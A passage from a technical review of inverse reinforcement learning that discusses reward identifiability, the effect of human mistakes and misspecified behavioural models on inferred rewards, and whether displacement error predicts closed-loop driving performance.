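The remedy for false positives is to keep the learned reward fixed, change the dynamics, the goal or the obstacles, compute a new policy, and compare it with what people do in the new situation. Berret and colleagues changed the goal by replacing the usual target point with a bar, and cost functions that had predicted nearly the same reaches to a point predicted different reaches to the bar.

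The slider example shows why one change may not be enough. Let the mark be at position m, and suppose there are two more costs, one under which the person aims to stop 2 cm short of the mark and another under which they aim for 80% of the distance to it. The third test below uses a stiffer slider, which doubles the cost of effort.

| Cost | Mark at 10 cm | Mark at 20 cm | Mark at 10 cm, stiffer slider |
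|---|---|---|---|
| Effort: (x − m)² + 0.25x² | 8 cm | 16 cm | 6.7 cm |
| Fixed spot: (x − 8)² | 8 cm | 8 cm | 8 cm |
| 2 cm short: (x − m + 2)² | 8 cm | 18 cm | 8 cm |
| 80% of the way: (x − 0.8m)² | 8 cm | 16 cm | 8 cm |

Moving the mark separates the effort reward from the fixed-spot reward. No position of the mark can separate the effort reward from the 80% rule, but the stiffer slider can. A test is useful only if the remaining rewards predict different behaviour in it, which the analyst can check by computing their policies before recording anyone.

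Cao and colleagues proved that an analyst who knows the exact policies for two sufficiently different environments, or for two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant, provided the reward is the same in both cases. Their condition for sufficient difference was hard to check, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

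In the gallery with 100 squares and five actions, one policy left 100 numbers free. If the analyst also watches the visitor in a second gallery, where the same actions lead to different squares, that adds another 100 unknowns. Both policies must come from the same 500 rewards, so comparing the two sets of equations gives 500 equations for 200 unknowns.

Many of these equations may be redundant. Rolland and colleagues arrange the dynamics and discount factors of the two environments in a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, which here means a rank of 199. If the two galleries were identical, the rank would be 100.

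The condition depends on the environments, not the behaviour, so an experimenter can use it to choose a second task in advance. It is fragile when the dynamics are only estimates, because a tiny error can change the matrix rank it relies on. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for that case. They also show that the reward is easier to identify when it has fewer unknowns, such as when it is a weighted sum of a few known features, but those features must be the right ones.

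*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, using only a logarithmic number of experiments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure that uses payments instead.

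Suppose a person's private reward for each state is between −1 and 1. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays, the private reward is at least zero. The experimenter then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying. If the person now leaves, the private reward is between 0 and 0.5. Each task halves the range, and the experimenter can do this for every state at once. After ten tasks, the midpoint of the range is within about 0.001 of the true reward. Because the subtracted amounts are in known units, the procedure also recovers the scale of the reward, leaving only the additive constant undetermined.

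People are unlikely to respond so reliably to a difference of 0.001, and an experimenter cannot rebuild a motorway for each test. Amin and colleagues therefore also study tasks that the experimenter does not choose. An agent proposes a policy for each new task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the proposal is worse by more than a tolerated loss, ε. The number of such mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward parameters.

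An agent can stay within this limit on mistakes without finding the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while learning nothing more about the reward. Trajectory error over many similar recordings can be low for the same reason.

### Transfer in experiments

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well learned rewards work in new situations. In simulated tasks, it measured whether new policies reached the goal, not how closely they matched a human path.

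BC-IRL is related to the bilevel search. It adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it takes actions closer to the demonstrated ones, measured by squared error. The BC-IRL paper compares it with several maximum-entropy methods, including adversarial IRL.

In the first task, a point had to move to the centre of a plane, and the researchers supplied four demonstrations from different starting places. They then trained new policies on each learned reward. Policies trained on the reward from f-IRL, a maximum-entropy method, ended with an average squared distance from the goal of 0.08 when they began from the original starting places and 1.04 when they began from new ones. For BC-IRL, the figures were 0.03 and 0.04.

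A map of the reward from adversarial IRL suggests why. The reward was high along the four demonstrated paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low elsewhere, so a policy that started away from the X had little to guide it. The reward from BC-IRL instead rose steadily towards the goal from every direction. Szot and colleagues attribute this to BC-IRL's training, in which the policy explores places outside the demonstrations and the reward has to guide it there too.

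Part of the failure came from the optimiser. From the new starting places, policies trained on the adversarial reward had an average squared distance of 0.53, though this varied greatly between the three training runs. Training for three times as long reduced the average to 0.08. The reward did peak close to the goal, but the policy needed much longer to find that peak.

In the second task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a point in space. The researchers supplied 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 0.2 m wide. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards, with goals from larger cubes. The largest cube had about 21 times the volume of the original, so most of its goals were outside the original one. For comparison, they also ran a behavioural clone without further training.

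| Width of the cube of goals | BC-IRL reward | Adversarial IRL reward | Behavioural clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m (as in the demonstrations) | 100% | 96% | not reported |
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 0.4 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The two rewards differed by only four percentage points with the original goals, which would have given an analyst little reason to prefer either, but they differed by 42 points with the widest range of goals. On that range, the adversarial reward did no better than the clone, even though working in new situations is one of the main reasons to learn a reward. It had still done far better than the clone with goals from the 0.4 m cube, so a reward can work after a moderate change in goals and fail after a larger one.

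In the experiment, BC-IRL's reward remained useful over a wider range of goals, but that doesn't show it was the demonstrator's true reward. Even BC-IRL failed about a quarter of the time in the hardest test, and longer training might have improved either result, as it did in the first task.

### What new tasks cannot settle

No number of tests can remove all the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that nobody's actions can influence, such as the weather. Giving a driver five extra points for every minute of rain adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so nobody can tell from any collection of drives whether the driver enjoys rain.

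This ambiguity is harmless for planning a drive, since the best route is the same either way. Rolland and colleagues therefore look for a weaker guarantee than full identification. They give a condition under which any reward that fits two people's behaviour in two environments also produces an optimal policy in a third. But a planner could not learn from recorded drives whether the driver would be happier in a drier city.

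Whether a second environment can rule out potential shaping depends on the form of the reward. Cao, Rolland and their colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, where a suitable second environment removes all ambiguity except an added constant. If the reward may also depend on the next state, shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under all dynamics, so changing the roads or obstacles cannot reveal it. Shaping affects the optimal policies only if the discount factor changes. In the bridge example, a planner that reused the shaped reward without discounting would lose one point by crossing the bridge, because the 9 points gained on arriving would no longer cancel the 10 points lost on leaving.

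The reward remains ambiguous for places and choices that none of the tests included, and a wrong reward can still do harm there. If an analyst blocks destination A and the person goes to B, this shows that the person prefers B to C, but not whether they prefer C to some fourth place. These results also assume that the analyst has the right behavioural model. If the model is wrong, even well-chosen tasks can lead to the wrong reward.

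## Does reproducing what people did show what they wanted?

A reward whose policy reproduces what people did shows what they wanted only if they managed to do it. But people misjudge distances, act out of habit and lose track of their plans, so a reward that fits their behaviour closely will also fit their mistakes. How much this matters depends on what the reward is for.

### Predicting people and acting for them

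Suppose pedestrians step into the road slightly too early because they underestimate the speed of oncoming cars. A reward function that scores early crossing highly would help an automated car predict what they will do. But a robot guiding a blind pedestrian across the same road should wait for a safe gap, and if it optimised that reward function, it would lead the pedestrian out too early.

Skalse and Abate argue that inferred preferences need not match a person's true intentions if the purpose is imitation and the preferences help with it, but that the match is crucial if the purpose is to understand what the person wants.

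A learned reward can be useful even when it clearly isn't what the person wanted. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a 15-second web game in which players touch targets that vanish after one second. They learned rewards from two experts and used these rewards to set the points for other players, which raised the number of targets touched in some groups. The experts had earned one point for every target, but an expert who always went for nearby targets first would produce a learned reward that is higher for nearby ones, and so describes a strategy. Rucker and colleagues doubt that rewards learned from people are rewards "in a semantic sense", and prefer to treat them as information about behaviour.

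Economists face the same choice between summarising behaviour and inferring preferences, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like behavioural clones, models that only summarise behaviour can't show whether a change leaves people better off, but models that infer preferences can if people are rational. They describe one preference model of the Danish car market, which predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel would benefit most Danes. If buyers misjudge how much they will spend on fuel, a model could predict their purchases perfectly and still be wrong about their welfare.

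Google Maps has used a reward learned from 110 million trips to recommend routes. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL, and report that it improved route quality by 16–24%. Recommending a route means acting on a driver's behalf, so it matters whether drivers took a road because they liked it or because they didn't know a better one.

### Two centimetres short

Suppose the person with the slider wants to reach the mark at 10 cm and doesn't mind the effort, but misjudges the distance and stops at 8 cm every time. The true cost is the squared distance from 10 cm. An analyst compares it with a false cost, the squared distance from 8 cm.

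| Reward | Policy stops at | Trajectory error | Cost to the person if a machine follows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: wants 10 cm | 10 cm | 4 cm² | 0 |
| False: wants 8 cm | 8 cm | 0 | 4 |

The test chooses the false reward, and a machine that uses it to move the slider for the person will repeat the mistake.

More recordings don't help, because the person makes the same mistake each time. Allowing for random slips doesn't help either. If the analyst assumes that stops scatter evenly around the intended point, the best estimate of that point is the average stop, which is still 8 cm. This works only when overshoots and undershoots cancel out.

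Changing the task only partly helps, because a mistake that follows a consistent rule looks like a preference for following that rule. If a person trying to reach a mark always covers 80% of the distance, moving the mark rules out that they wanted to move 8 cm, but not that they wanted to go 80% of the way.

The problem arises partly because the test uses an optimiser that makes no such mistakes. If the analyst replaced it with a model of a person who covers only 80% of the intended distance, the true reward would predict 8 cm, with no error. But a model of a person who wants 8 cm and has perfect judgement would make the same prediction, as would a model of a person who wants 16 cm and habitually stops halfway. Trajectory error can't distinguish between these combinations.

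### A reward and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a general argument from this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. They assume that the observer sees only the policy, p(R), but knows it perfectly in every situation, so further recordings could add nothing.

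For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Putting −R into the opposite planner reverses the sign twice:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who wants to reach a mark and chooses the best action for that will stop at the mark, wherever the experimenter puts it. So will a person who wants to be as far from the mark as possible but always chooses the worst action for that. Their trajectory errors are equal in every test, although their rewards are exact opposites.

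Most people would reject the second description as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, can solve the problem. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program for one pair needs only a few extra instructions to produce the opposite pair, so the two lengths are nearly the same. More behavioural evidence can't favour either pair, because both always predict the same actions.

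Other pairs explain the behaviour without saying anything useful about it:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does whatever the person does | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

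A short program can build any of these from the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is probably more complex, because it also has to specify which habits are biases and how strong they are. In one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to specify how much of each price was due to the digits.

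This last step, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture, is the weakest part of the argument. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer called the corresponding assumption strong and unjustified but found the authors' later explanation convincing. Another complained that the paper had no experimental evidence about people. Also, if people really do pursue goals in a biased way, a program that works like this might be the shortest one that generates their behavior, even if it is long. But the argument from opposite pairs doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity gives little protection against getting the reward backwards.

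A machine that acts for a person without assuming anything about how they turn goals into actions could do the person a lot of harm. Regret is how much reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function that fits all of the person's behaviour and under which the machine's regret is at least half the largest possible.

### Assumptions from outside the data

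Analysts know more about people than they can learn from a set of trajectories. They know that people seldom pursue the opposite of what they want, and they can ask people what they want, give them instructions or run separate experiments. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such beliefs "normative assumptions", and they think that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Their result concerns what observers can learn from behaviour without such assumptions.

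In the slider example, modest assumptions are largely enough to distinguish what the person wanted from a mistake. An experimenter can tell the person that the slider stopped short and see whether they push it further. The experimenter can also pay people to stop at a mark and measure how far they miss it. These tests assume that corrections reveal mistakes and that people want the money. Someone who hated money but consistently failed to avoid it would behave the same way, though few analysts would worry about that possibility.

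Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win, and think she will because few hands beat hers. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think he will because he is playing so confidently. She would call in either case, but if Alice were a computer program, an analyst could check whether it calculates the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. The analyst would still have to know what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to establish in a brain.

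Outside assumptions are less decisive when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Under the effort cost described earlier, stopping at 8 cm is the best choice, because the last two centimetres aren't worth the extra work. Telling someone that they stopped short would help if they had misjudged the distance, but not if they were saving effort. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles break a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when they heard arguments for the other side. An analyst who asked them which of their choices were mistakes would get answers that depended on the arguments they had just heard.

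People may also buy a product because an advertisement manipulated them, and a system that learns from their purchases may infer that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same purchases could come from a rational customer with new preferences or from a customer whom the advertisement led to act against their old ones. If a company uses the learned reward to choose its advertisements, it can make the reward look more accurate by pushing people to behave as it predicts.

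### How wrong can the model of a person be?

No behavioural model is completely right. Skalse and Abate point out that most IRL methods assume people discount future rewards at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, while experiments suggest that neither is true. It therefore matters in practice whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the reward.

Some errors are harmless. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an analyst who misjudges how random the expert is gets only the scale of the reward wrong. The paper also considers experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective, provided that one nearby reward explains what they do in every environment. The learned reward then leads to policies about as good as the expert's own, apart from the usual error due to limited data, so they inherit the expert's mistakes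 without making them worse.

A model can also identify the best action despite being wrong about the randomness in people's choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate about Boltzmann models, which assume that people choose better actions more often. Such a model reliably identifies the best policies only if people choose the best actions most often. Suppose someone who wants to reach 10 cm stops there on 40% of trials, at 9 cm on 30% and at 8 cm on 30%. A Boltzmann model that can give each stopping point any reward will give 10 cm the highest. Choosing the single stopping point with the lowest squared error instead gives the average, 9.1 cm. Both methods give the wrong answer for the person who always stops at 8 cm.

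Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their result applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small a difference one allows between the model and the person's actual behaviour, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible.

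In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which end of the range gives more reward. The person chooses 1, so the analyst infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but the person greatly overvalues numbers in a tiny interval around 1. Narrowing this interval brings the person's overall behaviour closer to the analyst's model without improving the inference. The example is contrived, because the person's error affects exactly the choice the analyst observed, and a person would seldom choose a number in such a narrow interval. Hong and colleagues consider cases like this unlikely in practice.

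Their optimistic result applies when behaviour depends on the reward in a regular way:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply an action's probability falls as the reward parameter moves away from the value that makes the action most likely. If the probability falls sharply, a parameter that fits the behaviour nearly as well as possible can't be far from the best-fitting one. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

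The slider shows that D can be small even when the inferred target is wrong. Suppose the person's stops scatter around 8 cm with a standard deviation of σ, and the analyst's model has the same scatter around the point the person wants. Then c is 1/σ² and D is 2/σ², so the limit is 4 cm², which equals the squared error in the inferred target. The inferred target is therefore off by 2 cm whatever the scatter. But D falls from 2 when the scatter is 1 cm to 0.02 when it is 10 cm, and at 0.02 the analyst would need many trials to notice anything wrong with the model.

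The regularity condition rules out any action that becomes less attractive as the reward parameter rises and then more attractive again. It can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where going up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data would identify the reward if the behavioural model were right.

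The experiments used three grid worlds with a goal of unknown value, a less valuable stopping place on the way, and lava. The simulated people either cared too much about immediate rewards or underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model of the person, but less than proportionally.

Hong and colleagues tested real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the position of the pad. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a behavioural clone on their combined recordings. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. This is the slider mistake in a real task, and an analyst who assumed near-optimal play might well infer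 that the pad was too close to where people crashed. As the researchers gradually changed their model of the players from near-optimal play to the clone, the error in the inferred position shrank.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew where the pad was because they placed it. When the goal is unknown, a clone can show where people land without showing that they were aiming somewhere else.

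### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes may also change over time. A new viewer on a streaming service may try comedies and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers, and a reward function whose policy reproduces the whole history will encode those early experiments as preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in such cases.

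If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can do almost as well as the viewer by treating the latest choice as the best one. But under this assumption, no method can guarantee an accurate reward estimate for every option. For example, the choices of a viewer who ends up watching only thrillers don't reliably show whether that viewer prefers comedies or documentaries.

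The observer can learn more from a viewer who keeps choosing every genre at least occasionally but chooses the better ones more often. If the viewer's estimates of the genres become accurate over time, and the observer knows how random the choices are, the observer can work out how much better one genre is than another from how often the viewer chooses each. The same viewing record can therefore support a ranking of all the genres or only identify a favourite, depending on how the observer assumes the viewer chooses.

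### Doing better than the demonstrator

If the demonstrations are flawed, a good policy should depart from them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, complained that existing IRL methods looked for rewards that made demonstrations seem nearly optimal, and so could not do much better than the demonstrator. Their method, T-REX, learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It looks for a reward that explains the ranking, using this formula for the probability that trajectory B ranks above trajectory A:

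P(B above A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two trajectories. Training adjusts the reward to make the actual rankings probable. Unlike in ordinary IRL, a reward of zero everywhere can't explain the data well, because it gives every pair even odds.

Suppose the person with the slider ranks three attempts, from best to worst, as 8, 6 and 13 cm. If the reward falls with distance from an unknown target, ranking 8 above 6 puts the target above 7 cm, and ranking 6 above 13 puts it below 9.5 cm. If the person then ranks a fourth attempt, at 11 cm, above the one at 8 cm, the target must be above 9.5 cm, which contradicts the first ranking. The contradiction shows that the person made a mistake. The 13 cm attempt should rank above the 6 cm one because it is closer to the actual target of 10 cm. If the person corrects the order to 8, 13, 6, the target must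 be between 9.5 and 10.5 cm, even though the closest attempt was 1 cm away from it.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots and Atari video games. For the robots, they used partly trained policies as demonstrators and ranked the demonstrations by their true scores. The policies trained with T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A robot that runs twice as far as its demonstrator is far from the demonstrator's position for most of the run, so it would score poorly on trajectory error despite doing the task better. The method depends on the quality of the ranking, which adds information about what people want beyond what the demonstrations provide.

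Schwarzer and colleagues instead use past behaviour for which the reward is known. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference (SRI), trains a neural network to infer a reward directly from a set of trajectories. For each training task, the network receives some trajectories and a separate state, and learns to predict the reward in that state. Nobody has to specify how people turn rewards into actions. If hands in the training data always stop after 80% of the distance to the goal, the network can learn to place the goal 25% further from the start than the point where the hand stops.

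In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up, so a policy could reproduce them all perfectly without ever doing the task. Schwarzer and colleagues scored policies from 0, for no progress towards the goal, to 1, for reaching it. Policies trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three methods that learned directly from the gestures, including behavioural cloning and adversarial IRL, scored zero or less.

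They also tried demonstrations in which the arm circled around the wrong place. The results depended heavily on the amount of training data:

| Training tasks | States with known rewards, per task | Score for reaching | Score for picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Policy trained on the true reward | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

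These demonstrators were computer programs with fixed habits, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. With human demonstrators, researchers would have to collect behaviour on tasks whose goals are known, perhaps by assigning the goals. When the training states didn't cover all the states a policy might reach, SRI also sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

SRI's guarantee applies only if new people behave like those in the training data. Suppose the network has learned to correct for hands that cover 80% of the distance to the goal, and a new person overshoots a goal at 10 cm and stops at 11 cm. The network would put the goal at 13.75 cm, an error of 3.75 cm, while assuming that the person stopped at the goal would give an error of only 1 cm.

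## Do small errors go with good behaviour, and which behavioural measures do better?

A small displacement error is a poor guide to good driving when researchers compare planners (programs that choose a car's path) with different designs, and a better one when they compare versions of the same model. Driving provides the best evidence on this question because researchers can score the same planner both by how far its path is from a recorded human drive and by how well it drives in a simulator.

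Most of these studies score planners that contain no learned reward, and they use unsquared displacement. They test whether closeness to a human path is a sign of good behaviour, which matters for learned rewards too, but they don't show how well a reward has been learned. The simulators also give points for good driving rather than human-like driving, so a policy that copied people perfectly would lose points for their mistakes.

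### Displacement error and driving scores

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. The closed-loop scores came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. A planner's driving score on a route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a planner that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

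The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Since a lower error should go with a higher driving score, an ideal displacement error would have a correlation of −1 with the driving score. For seven planners, the correlation was −0.36 (p = 0.43, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up 43% of the time if the measures were unrelated).

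They also had results for eight planners on a rule-based score from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built on real drives. This score is open-loop too, but it doesn't measure distance from the human path. A simple simulation carries out the planner's four-second plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the score is

(no collision) × (stays on the road) × [5 × (time to collision) + 5 × (progress) + 2 × (comfort)] / 12

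Each term runs from 0 to 1, so leaving the road makes the whole score zero. The rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 (p = 0.002).

The rank correlation of −0.36 is in the expected direction, with smaller displacement errors going with better driving, and it doesn't show that displacement error is useless. With seven planners, a rank correlation has to be about 0.79 or stronger, in either direction, to be significant by the usual standard, so a moderately useful measure would normally fail the test. A standard approximation gives a range of about −0.9 to 0.5 for the true correlation, and about 0.5 to nearly 1 for that of the rule-based score.

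Removing a single planner can change the sign of the correlation. The correlation is −0.14, not −0.36, when recalculated from the seven pairs of scores printed in the paper. Without TCP, which has by far the largest displacement error and the lowest driving score, it rises to 0.37, which would mean that larger errors go with better driving.

The two samples also share only three planners, and the driving scores in the displacement comparison follow a version of the rules that is harsher on slow driving. These are the results for the three shared planners, with driving scores from the harsher version:

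| Planner | Displacement error | Rule-based score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 83.4 | 37.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 m | 86.5 | 52.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 m | 88.6 | 65.9 |

Displacement error ranks them in the reverse of the correct order, while the rule-based score ranks them correctly. A random ranking would produce each of these results one time in six.

The rule-based score agrees with the driving score partly because both penalise collisions and reward progress. It can still mislead, as it did for a planner called SafeDrive, which came third on the rule-based score but only fifth on the driving score. SafeDrive had the best marks of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower driving rank to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly.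 Progress alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored at least 97.8 out of 100 on avoiding collisions, so that measure barely distinguished them.

*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports displacement error and driving score for eleven planners on Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two works out at about −0.26, or about zero without AD-MLP, a planner that doesn't use cameras. Displacement error did identify AD-MLP as the worst planner, since it had both the largest error and the lowest driving score. But AD-MLP does exceptionally well on nuScenes, an older dataset in which about three-quarters of the scenes are simple straight driving. According to *LaWanle* (2026), displacement errors on nuScenes favour models that extrapolate the car's current motion.

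### Larger samples and single families

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between average displacement error and closed-loop score. The sample is too large for its size to explain that result, but it mixes 37 planners that follow hand-written rules with 46 that learned from data. *NAVSIM* notes that open-loop measures favour learned planners, while rule-based ones do well in closed-loop tests. Pooling the two could therefore hide a relationship that holds within each group.

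The same study tested a rule-based score similar to the one above. Its linear correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.83, and adding a second stage raised this to 0.89. In the second stage, the planner starts from positions near where the human driver was after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side, using camera images generated in advance. The score gives the most weight to starting positions close to where the planner's first plan would have ended. This stage tests, without a full simulation, whether a planner can recover from small mistakes.

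A single planner can also drive worse when its plans are closer to the human path. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes a planner called VaVAM driving through scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Its plans were typically 1.2 m from the human path in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in episodes it completed. This may be because a collision ends an episode before the car has had time to drift. A correction that moved the plans by only centimetres raised VaVAM's closed-loop score by 16.5 points. It raised UniAD's by 9.5 points, even though UniAD's plans ended up slightly further from the human route.

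The paper also reports that the planned car would overlap with another road user at 1.2% of the first points in the plans, 8.2% of the points at 2.5 seconds and 3.5% of the final points. Final displacement error uses only the final point, which comes after the most dangerous moment.

More accurate predictions of other road users don't always lead to better driving either. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found this in *Closing the Loop* when they connected several prediction models to planners. In some cases, models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better.

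Within one family of models, open-loop and closed-loop results agree much more closely. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, trained models of the same basic design on about 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the computing power used for training, the models' loss fell along a predictable curve and their results in closed-loop simulation improved. The loss was cross-entropy, which is low when a model gives a high probability to what people did next. This isn't a displacement error, but open-loop distance measures improved as well.

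*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar curves for behavioural clones trained on growing amounts of data. In both studies, extra training could have improved the two kinds of score separately, so reducing the open-loop error in some other way, such as training on displacement directly, might not make a car safer.

*Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) supports comparing trajectories rather than single actions. For one type of model, the error in the path produced by a series of steering and acceleration commands predicted closed-loop success better than the error in the commands themselves did.

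For learned rewards, this evidence better supports using displacement error to track one method as it gets more data than using it to choose between very different methods, as the museum study did.

### Asking people to rate trajectories

A recorded drive shows one thing a person did, which may not be the only good choice or even a good one. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, therefore asked people to judge several possible trajectories. They collected 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as animals or debris on the road, and introduced the Rater Feedback Score:

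1. A model proposes a varied set of five-second trajectories for the scene, and trained raters choose three. At least one must be good driving, and the other two may be worse.
2. The raters start each trajectory at 10 points. They take off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can take off more if several faults combine.
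3. A computer measures how far the tested plan is from each rated trajectory after 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated position has a rectangle around it, called a trust region, and a plan inside the rectangle gets the full rating.
4. Outside the rectangle, the score decays quickly. The computer takes the best of the three scores at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

For a car that starts at 11 m/s or more, the trust region at 3 seconds extends 4 m forwards and backwards and 1 m to each side. At 5 seconds the limits are 7.2 m and 1.8 m, and for a nearly stationary car all the limits are half as large. The formula for a single rated trajectory is

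score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the distance divided by the limit, calculated forwards and sideways, using whichever ratio is larger. Suppose a trajectory is rated 10 and a plan is 1.2 m to the side of it at both 3 and 5 seconds. At 3 seconds the plan is outside the region and scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. At 5 seconds it is inside and scores 10, so the average is about 8.2.

This score doesn't penalise a plan for differing from the recorded drive if raters like the alternative, and it allows four times as much error along the road as across it. But it doesn't fully solve the problem in the earlier example, where one car was 10 m late and another drove 2 m into the oncoming lane. If the human path was rated 10 and no other rated trajectory was close, both cars would score 4. Without the floor of 4, the dangerous car would score higher than the late one, at 3.8 against 1.8.

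The floor also removes differences between bad plans. A plan that exactly copies a trajectory rated 2 scores 4, the same as a plan that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left. Unlike the paper, the rules for Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* challenge use the rating of the closest trajectory instead of the best available score, and they apply the floor only outside the trust regions. Under those rules, the exact copy would score 2, less than the plan that turned the wrong way.

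The supplement to *WOD-E2E* tests the Rater Feedback Score in a simulator where other road users react to the car. The researchers made the car follow trajectories with known scores and used measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress to find the best one. The Rater Feedback Score picked the same trajectory 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average displacement error.

The supplement doesn't give the success rate for guessing, but it would be 33% if the choice was among the three rated trajectories. On that assumption, displacement error was better than chance but covered only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement, while the Rater Feedback Score covered about three-quarters. Displacement error also had a statistically significant relationship with the simulation results (p = 0.015).

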